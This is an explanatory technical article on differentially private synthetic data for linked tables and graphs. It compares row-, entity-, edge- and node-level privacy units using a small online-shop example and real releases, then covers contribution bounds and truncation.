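# Differentially private synthetic data for relational databases and graphs

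## Background on linked tables, graphs and differential privacy

A differentially private synthetic data generator is an algorithm that takes real records and outputs artificial ones with similar statistics, under a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one person's data. Researchers have refined such algorithms for about two decades, mostly for a single table in which each person fills one row. However, *Finding Connections* (2026) notes that much of the data that hospitals, banks, schools and government offices might release sits in relational databases, where the information about one person is spread across several tables. Graphs, such as social networks, do not fit the one-row-per-person format either.

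### Tables, keys and graphs

In a relational database, every row has a primary key, an identifier that no other row in its table shares. A row refers to a row in another table by storing that row's primary key in a column called a foreign key. The design dates from the 1970s. *Relational Deep Learning* (Fey, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that such databases hold 72% of the world's data.

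A small online shop will serve as the example throughout. Its Customers table has four rows:

| customer_id | age band | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18–34 | Leeds |
| 2 | 18–34 | York |
| 3 | 35–59 | Leeds |
| 4 | 60+ | York |

Its Orders table has six, each with a foreign key to the customer who placed the order:

| order_id | customer_id | category |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | books |
| 102 | 1 | books |
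| 103 | 1 | garden |
| 104 | 2 | books |
| 105 | 3 | toys |
| 106 | 3 | toys |

The shop also lets customers add each other as friends, and a Friendships table records the pairs:

| friendship_id | customer_a | customer_b |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 1 | 2 |
| 202 | 1 | 3 |
| 203 | 3 | 4 |

The link between Customers and Orders is one-to-many. A customer can have any number of orders (customer 4 has none), but each order belongs to exactly one customer. Friendships creates a many-to-many link between customers, because each of its rows holds two foreign keys, and a customer can have many friends who each have many friends. An order table with keys to both customers and products would also create a many-to-many link, since a customer can buy many products and a product can have many buyers.

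A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. The friendship network is a graph with four nodes (the customers) and three edges (the friendships). One can also draw the whole database as a graph, with a node for every row and an edge wherever a foreign key matches a primary key. *From Features to Structure* (2025) formally defines this "relational entity graph" and notes that the graph and the database can each be converted into the other, since both carry the same information. The shop's relational entity graph has 13 nodes and 12 edges, with six edges from orders to customers and two from each friendship row.

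An entity here means a person together with everything that belongs to them. In the drawing, Customer 1 as an entity takes up six of the 13 rows: one in Customers, three in Orders and two in Friendships.

### Why organisations release synthetic data

If the shop wants outside analysts to study its sales, it could keep the data and answer their questions one at a time, adding noise to each answer. *PrivLava* (Cai, Xiao and Cormode, 2023) explains that every noisy answer still reveals a little, so after enough questions the database can give no more accurate answers without excessive risk. A synthetic copy does not limit the number of questions in this way, provided that the copy itself is private. It also suits work that involves looking at individual rows. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions debugging, filtering and labelling by hand, which are awkward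 or impossible when nobody may inspect the original.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists government initiatives in the United States, Britain and Israel that release census data in synthetic form. It also mentions a differentially private dataset that the UN's International Organization for Migration released to show the relations between victims of human trafficking and perpetrators.

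Synthetic data can expose real records, because a generative model can memorise records from its training data and reproduce them exactly or nearly so. In the extreme case, a generator could just copy its input. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued that synthesis makes re-identification "virtually impossible" because the original observations are no longer there. Ganev and De Cristofaro reject this argument, and they seem clearly right.

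Inspecting synthetic data is not enough to show that it protects privacy. An older standard, k-anonymity, requires every released record to match at least k − 1 others. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic Tabular Data* that a generator can meet this standard by printing each real record k times. Many vendors instead measure how close the synthetic rows are to the real ones. These tests are based on averages or low percentiles, so a dataset can pass them and still expose a few unusual people. In the large benchmark of *Synth-MIA* (2025), similarity scores correlated only weakly with the success of attacks, and higher-quality synthetic data leaked more. A privacy guarantee therefore has to constrain the algorithm that produces the data.

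### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is such a constraint. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset". Take two neighbouring databases D and D′, which differ in exactly one protected unit. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

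$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The inequality must hold in both directions, so seeing the output cannot make anyone much surer that the unit was present or that it was absent. The formula does not define the unit, which could be a row, a customer with all their orders, or a friendship, and the guarantee means something different for each choice.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. When δ is zero, ε = 0.1 means that no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with the unit as without it. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues call values under one strong and values below ten reasonable. Near ε = 10 the bound alone rules out very little, and anyone who defends such a value is relying on real attackers being weaker than the attacker in the definition, who may know every other record in the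 database and have unlimited computing power.

The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure of the strict bound. Practitioners usually keep it below 1/n, where n is the number of protected units. One common choice is 1/n^1.1, which is about 0.00004 for 10,000 customers.

Under one convention, neighbouring databases differ by the addition or removal of one unit. Under another, they differ by the replacement of one unit with another. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same ε gives roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement convention. Published values of ε can therefore be compared only after checking which convention each one uses.

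### One noisy count

Algorithms usually meet the definition by adding random noise. The amount depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most the statistic can change between neighbouring databases. In *Sok*, a survey of differential privacy on graphs, Mueller, Usynin and colleagues (2022) give the two versions in use. The L1 sensitivity Δ₁ measures this change as the sum of the absolute changes in the released numbers, and the L2 sensitivity Δ₂ measures it as the square root of the sum of their squares.

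Suppose the shop has grown to 10,000 customers, of whom 1,200 live in Leeds, and wants to publish that count with ε = 0.5. Adding or removing one customer changes the count by at most 1, so both sensitivities are 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with scale Δ₁/ε, here 1/0.5 = 2. If the draw is +1.7, the shop publishes 1,201.7. If one Leeds customer were missing, the true count would be 1,199 and the same output would require a draw of +2.7. The ratio of the two probability densities is e^(−1.7/2) / e^(−2.7/2) = e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the largest ratio that ε = 0.5 permits. The noise is small relative to the count, since 95% of draws fall within 6 of zero.

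The Gaussian mechanism draws noise from a normal distribution instead. For ε below one, a standard deviation of Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is enough, or about 9.1 when δ = 0.00004. For a single count, this is more noise than the Laplace mechanism adds. The Gaussian mechanism has the advantage when one customer affects many numbers. If a customer changes 100 counts by 1 each, Δ₁ is 100 but Δ₂ is only 10.

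### Composition and post-processing

A synthetic database needs far more than one count, and every further look at the real data uses up budget. Under basic composition the costs simply add, so 100 counts at ε = 0.1 each come to ε = 10. Advanced composition gives a tighter total in return for a slightly larger δ. For k steps at ε each, the total is

$$\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}\,\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1),$$

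where δ′ is the extra allowance for failure. With δ′ = 0.00001 the same 100 counts cost about 5.85, and current accounting software does better still. Counts over disjoint groups are cheaper. If every customer has one city, publishing the Leeds count and the York count costs only the larger of the two budgets.

Post-processing the output of a differentially private algorithm does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Anyone can round the output, correct it or fit a model to it, as long as they do not return to the real data. A privately trained generator can therefore produce any number of synthetic rows without further privacy loss. Retraining it on the real data adds to the privacy loss.

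### The single-table recipe

The most successful generators for single tables work from marginals, which are tables of counts for every combination of values of a few columns. The shop's marginal on age band and city has six cells, and each customer adds 1 to exactly one of them. Its sensitivity is therefore 1, and adding columns would not change that.

Counting every combination of all columns at once is hopeless for realistic data. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, describe a competition on US census records with 98 columns, which allow about 5 × 10^205 different rows. Their winning entry measured only marginals on one, two or three columns. The general recipe has four steps:

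1. Select marginals. An expert or an algorithm picks sets of columns that vary together. If the algorithm consults the real data to choose, the choice costs budget too.
2. Add noise. The generator computes each marginal and adds Gaussian noise to every cell. One customer affects one cell in each of m marginals, so the L2 sensitivity of the whole collection is √m.
3. Fit a graphical model. This is a compact description of the joint distribution of all columns, with edges between the columns that depend directly on one another. The fitting procedure searches for the distribution P that minimises Σ ‖M_C(P) − y_C‖², where M_C(P) is P's marginal on the column set C and y_C is the noisy one.
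4. Sample rows. The generator fills in one column after another, each conditioned on earlier ones. In the example that Cai, Xiao and Yang (2025), in *PrivPetal*, work through, it draws a person's education, then marital status given education, then age given both, then employment given age.

McKenna and colleagues ran the middle steps on 1,000 census records, using two marginals (sex by labour force, and labour force by schooling) and noise with a standard deviation of 50. The noisy count of women in the labour force was −21; the true count was 23. The two noisy tables also gave different totals for people outside the labour force, 443 and 458. The fitted model raised the negative count to zero and gave both tables the same total, 437. Summed over all cells, the error fell from about 251 to 213 in one table and from 295 to 272 in the other.

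That gain used no extra privacy budget, but the tables now agreed on a total that was still 90 above the true figure of 347. The model could also estimate a marginal that nobody had measured, sex by schooling, but its estimate was 219 women in school when the records had 103. Noise of 50 is large for 1,000 people, but it would hardly show in a large cell of the contest's practice data, which had 661,000 records.

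Neural networks are the main alternative. In the benchmarks that Cormode and colleagues review, most private generators built on adversarial networks, which train one network to fool another, poorly reproduced even the counts of values in single columns. When they wrote, there were still no systematic comparisons with newer diffusion and language models.

### What links add

The recipe treats rows as independent samples from one distribution. In the shop's Orders table that assumption fails as soon as somebody orders twice. In *PrivLava*, Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correlation that a synthetic version of linked tables has to preserve:

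- between columns of the same table, such as age band and city in Customers;
- between rows of the same group, such as the orders of one customer (customer 3 bought toys twice);
- between tables, such as a customer's age band and what they buy.

Single-table generators handle only correlations between columns within a table. Suppose the shop synthesised Customers and Orders well but separately, then assigned each synthetic order to a random customer. Each table would look right by itself, but repeat toy purchases would no longer cluster among the same customers, and pensioners and students would buy similar things. The heaviest buyers would also disappear, because random assignment evens out the number of orders per customer. The Friendships table adds similar patterns. If friends tend to live in the same city, that pattern depends on two foreign keys, and pairing customers at random would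 erase it.

### Membership attacks

A membership attack tries to tell from the released data whether a given record or entity was in the real data. It is the usual way to measure leakage, and ε limits its success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. An attack that flags 40 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members has a TPR of only 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but 40 of its 41 flags are correct. Average scores can hide such confident identifications, so researchers have argued for judging attacks by their TPR at a low FPR, as *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports.

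## Row-level, entity-level, edge-level and node-level guarantees compared

NIST's glossary defines the *unit of privacy* as the choice of which databases count as neighbours. That choice is easy for a single table with one row per person, but the shop's database allows at least five choices.

### One row

Under row-level privacy, two databases are neighbours if removing a single row from any table of one produces the other. NIST calls this *event-level privacy*, and a row often does record one event, such as a transaction. Removing order 103 from the shop's database produces a neighbour. A generator with a small row-level ε therefore hides whether Customer 1 has ever bought anything for the garden. It gives weaker protection to the fact that Customer 1 buys books, because two rows show it.

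Foreign keys complicate the definition of neighbouring databases. If the shop deletes only Customer 1's row, three orders and two friendships point to a customer who does not exist. Every customer has this problem, since even Customer 4, who has never ordered, has a friend. A designer can accept such broken databases as neighbours, or can let neighbours differ in the values of a row instead of its presence. If only valid databases count, a customer's orders and friendships must be deleted before the customer's own row, so removing Customer 1 takes six steps.

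### One row and its links

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation for Relational Databases* (Alim, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader neighbouring relation. Two databases are neighbours if they differ only in the values of one row in one table, which can change in any way, and in any of the links attached to that row. In the paper's example, one table lists students, another lists teachers, and a link connects a student to a teacher whose course they take. A neighbouring database might replace a first-year history student with a final-year chemistry student who takes entirely different courses. Each student and each teacher has one row, so the definition covers everything the database holds about either.

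Neighbouring databases have the same number of rows in each table, so an algorithm may use the true number of students without adding noise. NIST's entry *bounded differential privacy* notes this consequence for definitions that change one person's data instead of adding or removing a person.

The definition fits the shop less well. A neighbouring database can change Customer 1's age band and city and reassign orders 101, 102 and 103 to Customer 4, but it must still contain all three orders, two for books and one for a garden item.

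How much this matters depends on what the contents of an order reveal. If nothing in an order row points to its buyer, hiding the link protects the buyer well. But suppose the grown shop sells diabetes supplies, and one customer placed 50 of the 60 orders in that category. An attacker who knows everybody else's orders wants to learn whether this customer has diabetes. A neighbouring database can differ in the customer's links or in the contents of one order, so it still contains at least 59 orders for diabetes supplies. A generator can therefore reproduce the count of 60 almost exactly and still satisfy the definition with a small ε. Reaching a database with no trace of these purchases takes 51 steps, one for the customer's row and links and one for each of the 50 orders.

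### One primary row and everything that depends on it

*PrivLava*, by Cai and colleagues, closes this gap with a definition that follows foreign keys. The designer chooses one table as the primary private table. Another row depends on a row of that table if it refers to that row through a foreign key, either directly or through a chain of other rows. Two databases are neighbours if deleting one row of the primary private table, along with every row that depends on it, turns one database into the other. *PrivPetal*, also by Cai and colleagues, uses the same definition.

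With Customers as the primary private table, deleting Customer 1 also deletes orders 101 to 103 and friendships 201 and 202, which leaves seven of the 13 rows. If the shop had a Returns table with keys to Orders, any returns of those three orders would be deleted too. Entity-level privacy for data with foreign keys is based on this kind of deletion, so a single deletion removes all of the 50 orders for diabetes supplies.

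A version of the definition that replaces one customer with another would keep the number of customers fixed, but not the number of orders. Swapping Customer 1 for somebody who has never ordered shrinks the Orders table from six rows to three. Under this version, the shop could publish its exact number of customers, but would still have to add noise to its number of orders.

The direction of the foreign keys affects which tables are protected. Tables that do not depend on the primary private table count as public, and the generator may publish them unchanged. This is harmless for a product catalogue, but it can expose personal data in the census example that both papers use. Each row of the individuals table there has a key to a household, and in *PrivPetal* the households table records whether the household owns its home. If households is the primary private table, deleting a household also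 deletes its members. If individuals is the primary private table, the households table does not depend on it, so the home-ownership column would count as public. A designer who picked the individuals table in order to protect individuals would make the serious mistake of leaving that column unprotected.

The definition also relies on the keys to record whom a row is about. If Customer 2 orders a gift for Customer 1, the order carries only Customer 2's key, so it remains when Customer 1 is deleted. If the Customers table had a "referred by" column with keys pointing back to Customers, each referred customer would depend on the person who referred them. Deleting one customer could then delete everyone they had referred, directly or indirectly. *PrivPetal* rules out private tables that depend on themselves.

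### Edges and nodes

Work on graphs uses two definitions of its own. Under edge-level privacy, neighbouring graphs differ in one edge, so deleting the friendship between Customers 1 and 2 gives a neighbour that still has all four customers. Under node-level privacy, they differ in one node and all its edges, so deleting Customer 1 also removes two friendships. This leaves three customers and one friendship, between Customers 3 and 4.

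Edge-level privacy hides whether two particular people are friends, but not roughly how many friends someone has. Suppose a customer of the shop has 500 friends. If the shop publishes that number with Laplace noise at an edge-level ε of 0.5, 95% of draws will fall within 6 of 500. That may be good enough for friendships between customers. But if someone in a network of phone calls has called twenty cancer clinics, hiding any one of those edges gives them little protection.

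Node-level privacy is far more demanding than edge-level privacy. One node in a network of 10,000 customers can have up to 9,999 edges, and the guarantee has to cover all of them.

Whether node-level privacy protects a whole entity depends on what each node represents. In the friendship network, each person is one node, so node-level privacy protects all of a person's friendships. In the relational entity graph, where every row is a node, deleting the node for Customer 1 removes one row and five links but leaves the nodes for the three orders and two friendships. Node-level privacy on that graph is close to Alim and colleagues' definition and has the same gap.

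The table applies all five relations to Customer 1.

| Neighbours differ in | Example from the shop | What it hides | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row of any table | Order 103 | Any single order or friendship | Habits that show in several rows, such as buying books |
| One row and all its links | Customer 1's age band, city and links | The row's values and what it connects to | The contents of the customer's orders |
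| One row of the primary private table and every row that depends on it | Customer 1, three orders, two friendships | Whether the customer is in the database, and everything keyed to them | Public tables, and facts about the customer under someone else's key |
| One edge | The friendship of Customers 1 and 2 | Whether two people are friends | Who is in the network, and roughly how many friends each has |
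| One node and all its edges | Customer 1 and two friendships | Whether a person is in the network, and all their friendships | Whatever lies outside the graph, such as orders |

### What a row-level guarantee is worth to an entity

A row-level guarantee still gives an entity some protection. Its strength follows from applying the definition repeatedly, a result known as group privacy. Let D₀ be the database with all k rows of the entity, and let D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k be the databases that remain as the rows go one by one. Each is a neighbour of the next, so for the first two steps

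$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] + \delta \le e^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta\right) + \delta.$$

The factor is now e^(2ε), and the allowance for failure has grown from δ to (1 + e^ε)δ. After k steps,

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

The same argument works in the other direction. An entity with k rows therefore has a budget of kε, while its δ grows exponentially in k. For a row-level ε of 0.5 and δ of 0.00004, the results are:

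| Rows | ε for the entity | Largest factor between the probabilities | δ for the entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 0.0091 |
| 50 | 25 | 72 billion | above 1 |

With 10,000 customers, practitioners would want δ below 0.0001, but the entity's δ at ten rows is about 90 times that limit. At 50 rows it exceeds 1, and the inequality holds for any mechanism because no probability can exceed 1. Bringing the entity's δ back to 0.00004 would require a row-level δ below 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the entity's ε would still be 25, which is too large to be of much use.

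These figures are upper bounds, and some algorithms stay well below them. Suppose the shop publishes its total number of orders with Laplace noise of scale 2. A customer with 50 orders shifts the total by 50, so the factor can reach e^25. If the shop instead publishes the number of different customers who have ordered, with the same noise, deleting all 50 orders changes the figure by only 1, and the customer has an ε of 0.5. Generators fitted to row counts are more like the first case, so it seems wise to assume the upper bound unless someone has proved a tighter one.

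Row-level privacy also protects people unequally. In the small shop, a row-level ε of 0.5 becomes 3 for Customer 1, 1.5 for Customer 2, 2.5 for Customer 3 and 1 for Customer 4. The people with the most rows get the weakest guarantee, and in a hospital's database those would tend to be the sickest patients. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the blogger Ted, describes a real case, Facebook's data on shared web links. The protected unit is a single action, such as viewing or sharing a link. Facebook set the noise so that 99% of users have an ε of 0.41 for each type of action. Across all types, 96.6% of users have an ε of 1.69, and the rest have weaker protection.

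To guarantee every customer an ε of 0.5 this way, the shop would have to limit k, which is why entity-level generators cap how much one entity can contribute. With a cap of 50 rows, the row-level ε would have to be 0.01, and the Laplace noise on a count would be 50 times larger than at an ε of 0.5.

### Households and their members

When neighbouring databases differ by adding or removing one household, the guarantee for an individual member can be weaker than the guarantee for the household. The example data in *PrivPetal* include a household whose members are 40, 35, 12 and 10 years old. An attacker who wants to know whether the 12-year-old lives there must distinguish a database in which the household has four members from one in which it has three. Both databases contain the same number of households, so they are not neighbours. Getting from one to the other takes two steps, removing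 the four-person household and then adding the three-person version. By the group-privacy formula, ε becomes 2ε and δ becomes (1 + e^ε)δ over these two steps. At ε = 0.5, the child's guarantee is therefore ε = 1, with a δ about 2.65 times as large.

Some statistics reach this bound. In a table that counts households by composition, removing the child moves the household from the cell for two adults and two children to the cell for two adults and one child. This changes two cells by 1 each, whereas adding or removing a whole household changes only one cell. The privacy loss is smaller for the total population. If no household has more than four members, the noise has to cover a change of four people, and removing the child changes the total by only one, so the loss is ε/4. Under the replacement convention, the problem does not arise because altering one member is a single step.

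Converting in the other direction is more expensive for large families. A person-level ε becomes 5ε for a household of five.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* argues that protecting individuals may be too weak when the statistics concern families or households. It suggests device or account identifiers as a practical way to protect a household, for instance when everyone at home talks to the same voice assistant. A shared shop account would work similarly, since all the household's orders would depend on one row in Customers. However, a person with two accounts would count as two entities, so their guarantee would be 2ε. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau chose the person as its unit, according to Ted.

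The UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, faces the choice with a more complicated database. Its registration data for each country fill 12 linked tables, according to OpenDP's *The UNHCR uses Differential Privacy for their Microdata Library* (2025). Some tables record assistance to a registration group, which is a set of people who register together, such as a family. Others record facts about one member, such as past jobs. Kohli's *Differentially Private Synthetic Microdata* describes the plan to make registration data available for the first time, in synthetic form.

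OpenDP reports an ε of 0.125 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ for the table of individuals, with the individual as the unit. The ε for that table is still small when the unit is a family, at 0.625 for a family of five. A person's overall guarantee also depends on the other tables that contain their data. If all 12 tables used an ε of 0.125 per person, for example, basic composition would give a total of 1.5.

### Rows with more than one owner

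Friendship 201 belongs equally to Customer 1 and Customer 2. Under the definition in *PrivLava*, removing either customer also removes the friendship, so each has full protection for it. The same is true of a bank transfer with keys to both the payer and the payee. The drawback is that busy accounts own many rows, and the noise has to be large enough to cover them.

If a bank assigns each transfer to the payer alone, an entity-level guarantee protects everybody's spending but almost nobody's income. Consider a landlord who receives rent from 30 tenants. Hiding the landlord's income requires deleting a transfer from each tenant's data. Under the add-or-remove convention, each deletion counts as two steps, because it removes the tenant's old data and adds the altered version. The tenants account for 60 steps and the landlord's own removal for one more, so an ε of 0.5 becomes 30.5.

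Many-to-many links between two groups of people raise a similar problem. If a school makes Students its primary private table, the enrolments depend on it but the Teachers table does not, so the teachers' data are treated as public. Alim and colleagues avoid this by letting neighbouring databases differ in a row of either table. The noise then has to cover whichever kind of person has more links, so a teacher with 200 students will usually affect it more than a student with six teachers.

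A single row can also describe two people without a key that indicates this. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) describes the Ministry of Health's release of synthetic records of the country's 2014 live births, with an ε of 9.98 and a δ of zero. Ted gives the unit as the birth of a single baby. Each record also describes the mother, and the guarantee covers them both as long as she appears only once. A woman who gave birth in January and again in December would have two records, and the bound on her privacy loss would double to 19.96.

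### The victim-perpetrator dataset

The International Organization for Migration (IOM) and Microsoft had to choose a privacy unit for their synthetic dataset on human trafficking, which covers both victims, the obvious people to protect, and perpetrators. The dataset draws on the case records of more than 17,000 victims and on their accounts of more than 37,000 perpetrators, from 2005 to 2022. Microsoft's announcement explains why the partners used differential privacy but gives neither an ε nor a unit. Ted lists an ε of 12, a δ of 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the victim as the unit.

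The victim is clearly the right unit of protection, but the privacy budget is large. Microsoft says that traffickers must not be able to identify known victims in the published data. Traffickers may know a great deal about the people they exploited, so the well-informed attacker in the formal definition is more realistic here than in most settings. At ε = 12, the bound allows one victim's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 163,000, so the victims' safety depends on the algorithm leaking much less than the bound allows.

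The guarantee gives perpetrators almost no protection. If ten victims describe the same trafficker, that person's data are spread over ten entities. Deleting the trafficker while keeping the victims takes two steps per victim, or 20 in total, which gives an ε of 240. The partners may have wanted this, since IOM hopes the data will help prosecute offenders. But a person whom victims wrongly identified would have no more protection than a guilty one.

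*Towards synthetic data justice for development* (Ravn, 2025) lists the other releases from the same collaboration. A 2021 release covered 156,000 survivors and used k-anonymity. The 2024 and 2025 releases covered 206,000 and 222,000 survivors, respectively, and used differential privacy. If a survivor's record went into several differentially private releases, their total privacy budget combines the budgets of those releases. Anyone who was also in the 2021 release has no finite total, because k-anonymity provides no ε.

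Ravn also objects that this kind of privacy protects only individuals. Even if no record can be traced to a person, the data make trafficked people visible as a group, and policies based on the data can affect every member. The objection is correct, and reducing ε would not resolve it. Differential privacy is designed to preserve patterns that do not depend on any one unit, and researchers want this dataset for those patterns.

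### NIST's advice on choosing the unit

The public draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) calls the unit of privacy in many ways more important to real-world privacy than the value of ε. NIST published the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) and describes the later changes as making the language more precise. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, from a book for practitioners, takes much the same view and warns that units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals.

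Near and Darais recommend starting with user-level privacy, which is entity-level privacy with a person as the entity. The designer should then think of specific harms, write each as a pair of situations an attacker would like to tell apart, and check whether the two corresponding databases are neighbours. If they are not, the stated ε does not apply to that harm.

In one example, a customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a café sold in October. An attacker who knows everyone else's purchases wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. The databases for these two cases differ by at least 172 transactions. With a row-level ε of 0.5, group privacy gives an ε of at least 86, which is practically no protection. If the unit of privacy is a customer's whole purchase history, the two databases are neighbours and the stated ε applies directly.

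The draft gives other examples of facts that row-level privacy does not protect. A taxi dataset can hide each trip and still reveal where a passenger lives. Smart-meter data can hide each reading and still show that a household runs power-hungry Bitcoin-mining equipment. Contribution limits that reset have a similar weakness. A daily cap protects what somebody did on one day but not what they do every day, whereas a cap on a person's total contributions gives user-level privacy.

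This advice is sound, but it assumes the designer already knows which rows belong to which user. For transfers, shared accounts and households, the designer has to decide this before applying the test.

Near and Darais also warn against comparing guarantees that have different units, even when ε and δ are identical. The difference is easy to miss. Google once shared mobility data with an ε of 0.66, and Ted recounts that the paper about it did not state the unit explicitly. The figure covered only whether a user had travelled between two particular areas in a particular week, but a reader could have taken it to cover all of the user's data. A clarification was published after other researchers pointed this out.

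The Wikimedia Foundation states its privacy units, which change over time. Its page-view statistics have an ε of 1 throughout, but the unit is 300 page views per day from July 2015 to early February 2017 and 30 per day for the six years after that. Somebody who viewed 300 pages in a day therefore has an ε of 1 in the earlier data and up to 10 in the later data.

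## Limiting how much one entity can contribute

Entity-level privacy has to cover the largest contribution an entity could make, even if no entity in the database contributes nearly that much. Dong, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-optimal Truncation for Differentially Private Query Evaluation with Foreign Keys*, illustrate the problem with a table of customers and a table of orders. The design of these tables sets no limit on how many orders one customer can place. The total number of orders therefore has infinite sensitivity, and the Laplace mechanism would need infinitely large noise.

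A different kind of noise would not help. No algorithm can satisfy entity-level privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 and also, on every possible database, give a total within 100 of the truth at least two-thirds of the time. If one did, we could run it on five neighbours of the shop's actual database, each made by adding one customer, with 300, 600, 900, 1,200 or 1,500 orders. On each neighbour, the output would land within 100 of that database's total with probability at least 2/3, so on the actual database it would land in the same range with probability at least (2/3)/e, or about 0.245. The five ranges do not overlap, yet their probabilities would add up to more than 1.2, which is impossible. The same argument works for a larger error or a larger ε, because we can always add more databases whose extra customers have more orders.

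If the shop declared a limit that no customer will ever reach, such as a million orders, the noise on the total at ε = 0.1 would have a scale of ten million and hide the real figure. The usual remedy is a much lower contribution bound, τ, which the algorithm enforces by truncation, removing rows until no entity has more than τ. One customer can then change the total by at most τ, so Laplace noise of scale τ/ε is enough.

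### Sampling rows or dropping entities

Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private SQL with Bounded User Contribution*, describe a query engine built at Google that enforces the bound by sampling. To count the shop's orders by category, it would work as follows:

1. Group each customer's orders by category, so that a customer has at most one row per category. Customer 1 gets "books: 2" and "garden: 1".
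2. Keep at most C of these rows per customer, picked at random. With C = 1, Customer 1 keeps either books or garden.
3. Clamp each value to a range fixed in advance. If the upper limit U is 1, "books: 2" becomes "books: 1".
4. Add up the rows in each category across customers and add Laplace noise of scale C × U/ε.
5. Leave out any category whose noisy number of customers falls below a threshold. A category with a single buyer would otherwise expose that buyer merely by appearing in the output.

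The product C × U serves as τ. The sampling in step 2 must be random, because keeping the first C rows would favour whatever the table lists first. It must also enforce a strict maximum, which a coin flip for each row would not do. The more recent library *DPSQL+* (2026) applies the limit both before and after step 5, so that customers do not use up their allowance on categories that never reach the output.

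Declaring a bound without enforcing it gives no protection. Wilson and colleagues showed this by counting rows in TPC-H, a standard benchmark database of customers, suppliers and orders, at ε = 0.1. With a bound of 373 rows per user, their engine had a median error of 0.18%. When they deliberately set the bound too low, at 1, their engine enforced it by dropping rows and lost 99.3% of the count. Two older engines, PINQ and Flex, accepted the same false bound but kept all the rows and added only enough noise for one row per user. Their errors were below 0.003%, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would have favored an engine that did not provide the stated privacy guarantee.

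*PrivateSQL* (Kotsogiannis, Tao and colleagues, 2019) drops whole groups of rows instead of sampling from them. The data owner first names a primary private table. The system then joins tables into the combinations that analysts are likely to need and publishes a private summary of each, which can consist of synthetic rows. A join can multiply one person's effect. In the paper's example, each household member's row includes the employment details of the head of the household, so a change in the head's job alters the rows of every member.

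PrivateSQL therefore inserts a truncation step before any join that could produce an unlimited number of rows. This step discards all rows whose key occurs more often than a threshold. With a threshold of 2, Customer 1 would lose all three orders, whereas sampling would keep two of them. When tables form a chain, the bounds multiply. If a customer can have up to four orders and each order up to three returns, one customer can affect up to 12 rows of the Returns table.

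### Bias and noise at 4 and 40 orders

Lowering the bound reduces the noise but discards more data. Suppose the shop has grown to 10,000 customers, of whom 9,500 have placed 4 orders each and 500 have placed 40 each, for a total of 58,000 orders. The shop wants a marginal of orders by product category and quarter, with 25 × 4 = 100 cells, at ε = 0.1. For simplicity, assume the orders are spread evenly, at 580 per cell.

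At τ = 40 the shop keeps every order, and each cell gets Laplace noise of scale 40/0.1 = 400. At τ = 4 the scale falls to 40. But each of the 500 heavy customers loses 36 orders, so sampling removes 18,000 orders in all, or 180 per cell.

| | τ = 4 | τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders kept | 40,000 | 58,000 |
| Bias per cell | −180 | 0 |
| Noise scale per cell | 40 | 400 |
| Expected absolute error per cell | about 180 | 400 |
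| Root-mean-square error of all cells added together | about 18,000 | about 5,700 |

For a single cell, τ = 4 is clearly better, although an error of 180 on a count of 580 is still poor. Intermediate bounds help only a little, and the lowest expected error is about 171, near τ = 8. Dropping the heavy customers would bias each cell by 200, which is slightly worse than sampling their orders. Gaussian noise would not remove the difference between the two bounds, because a customer could place all τ orders in one cell, so the L2 sensitivity is also τ.

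The ranking reverses when an analyst adds enough cells together. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, but bias has the same sign in every cell, so it adds up. With this data, τ = 40 gives the better answer for sums of about ten cells or more. This matters for synthetic data because the publisher does not know which sums people will compute.

The higher bound also does better with a larger privacy budget or more data. Above an ε of about 0.22, τ = 40 gives less error even for single cells. With ten times as many customers of each kind, the bias at τ = 4 would grow to 1,800 per cell while the noise stayed the same. For averages, Wilson and colleagues also advise erring on the high side, especially with large datasets. In their analysis, the error from clamping too low grows with the square of the shortfall, while the noise grows only in proportion to the limit and shrinks as the dataset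 grows. That advice fails for single cells in the shop at ε = 0.1 because the dataset is so small.

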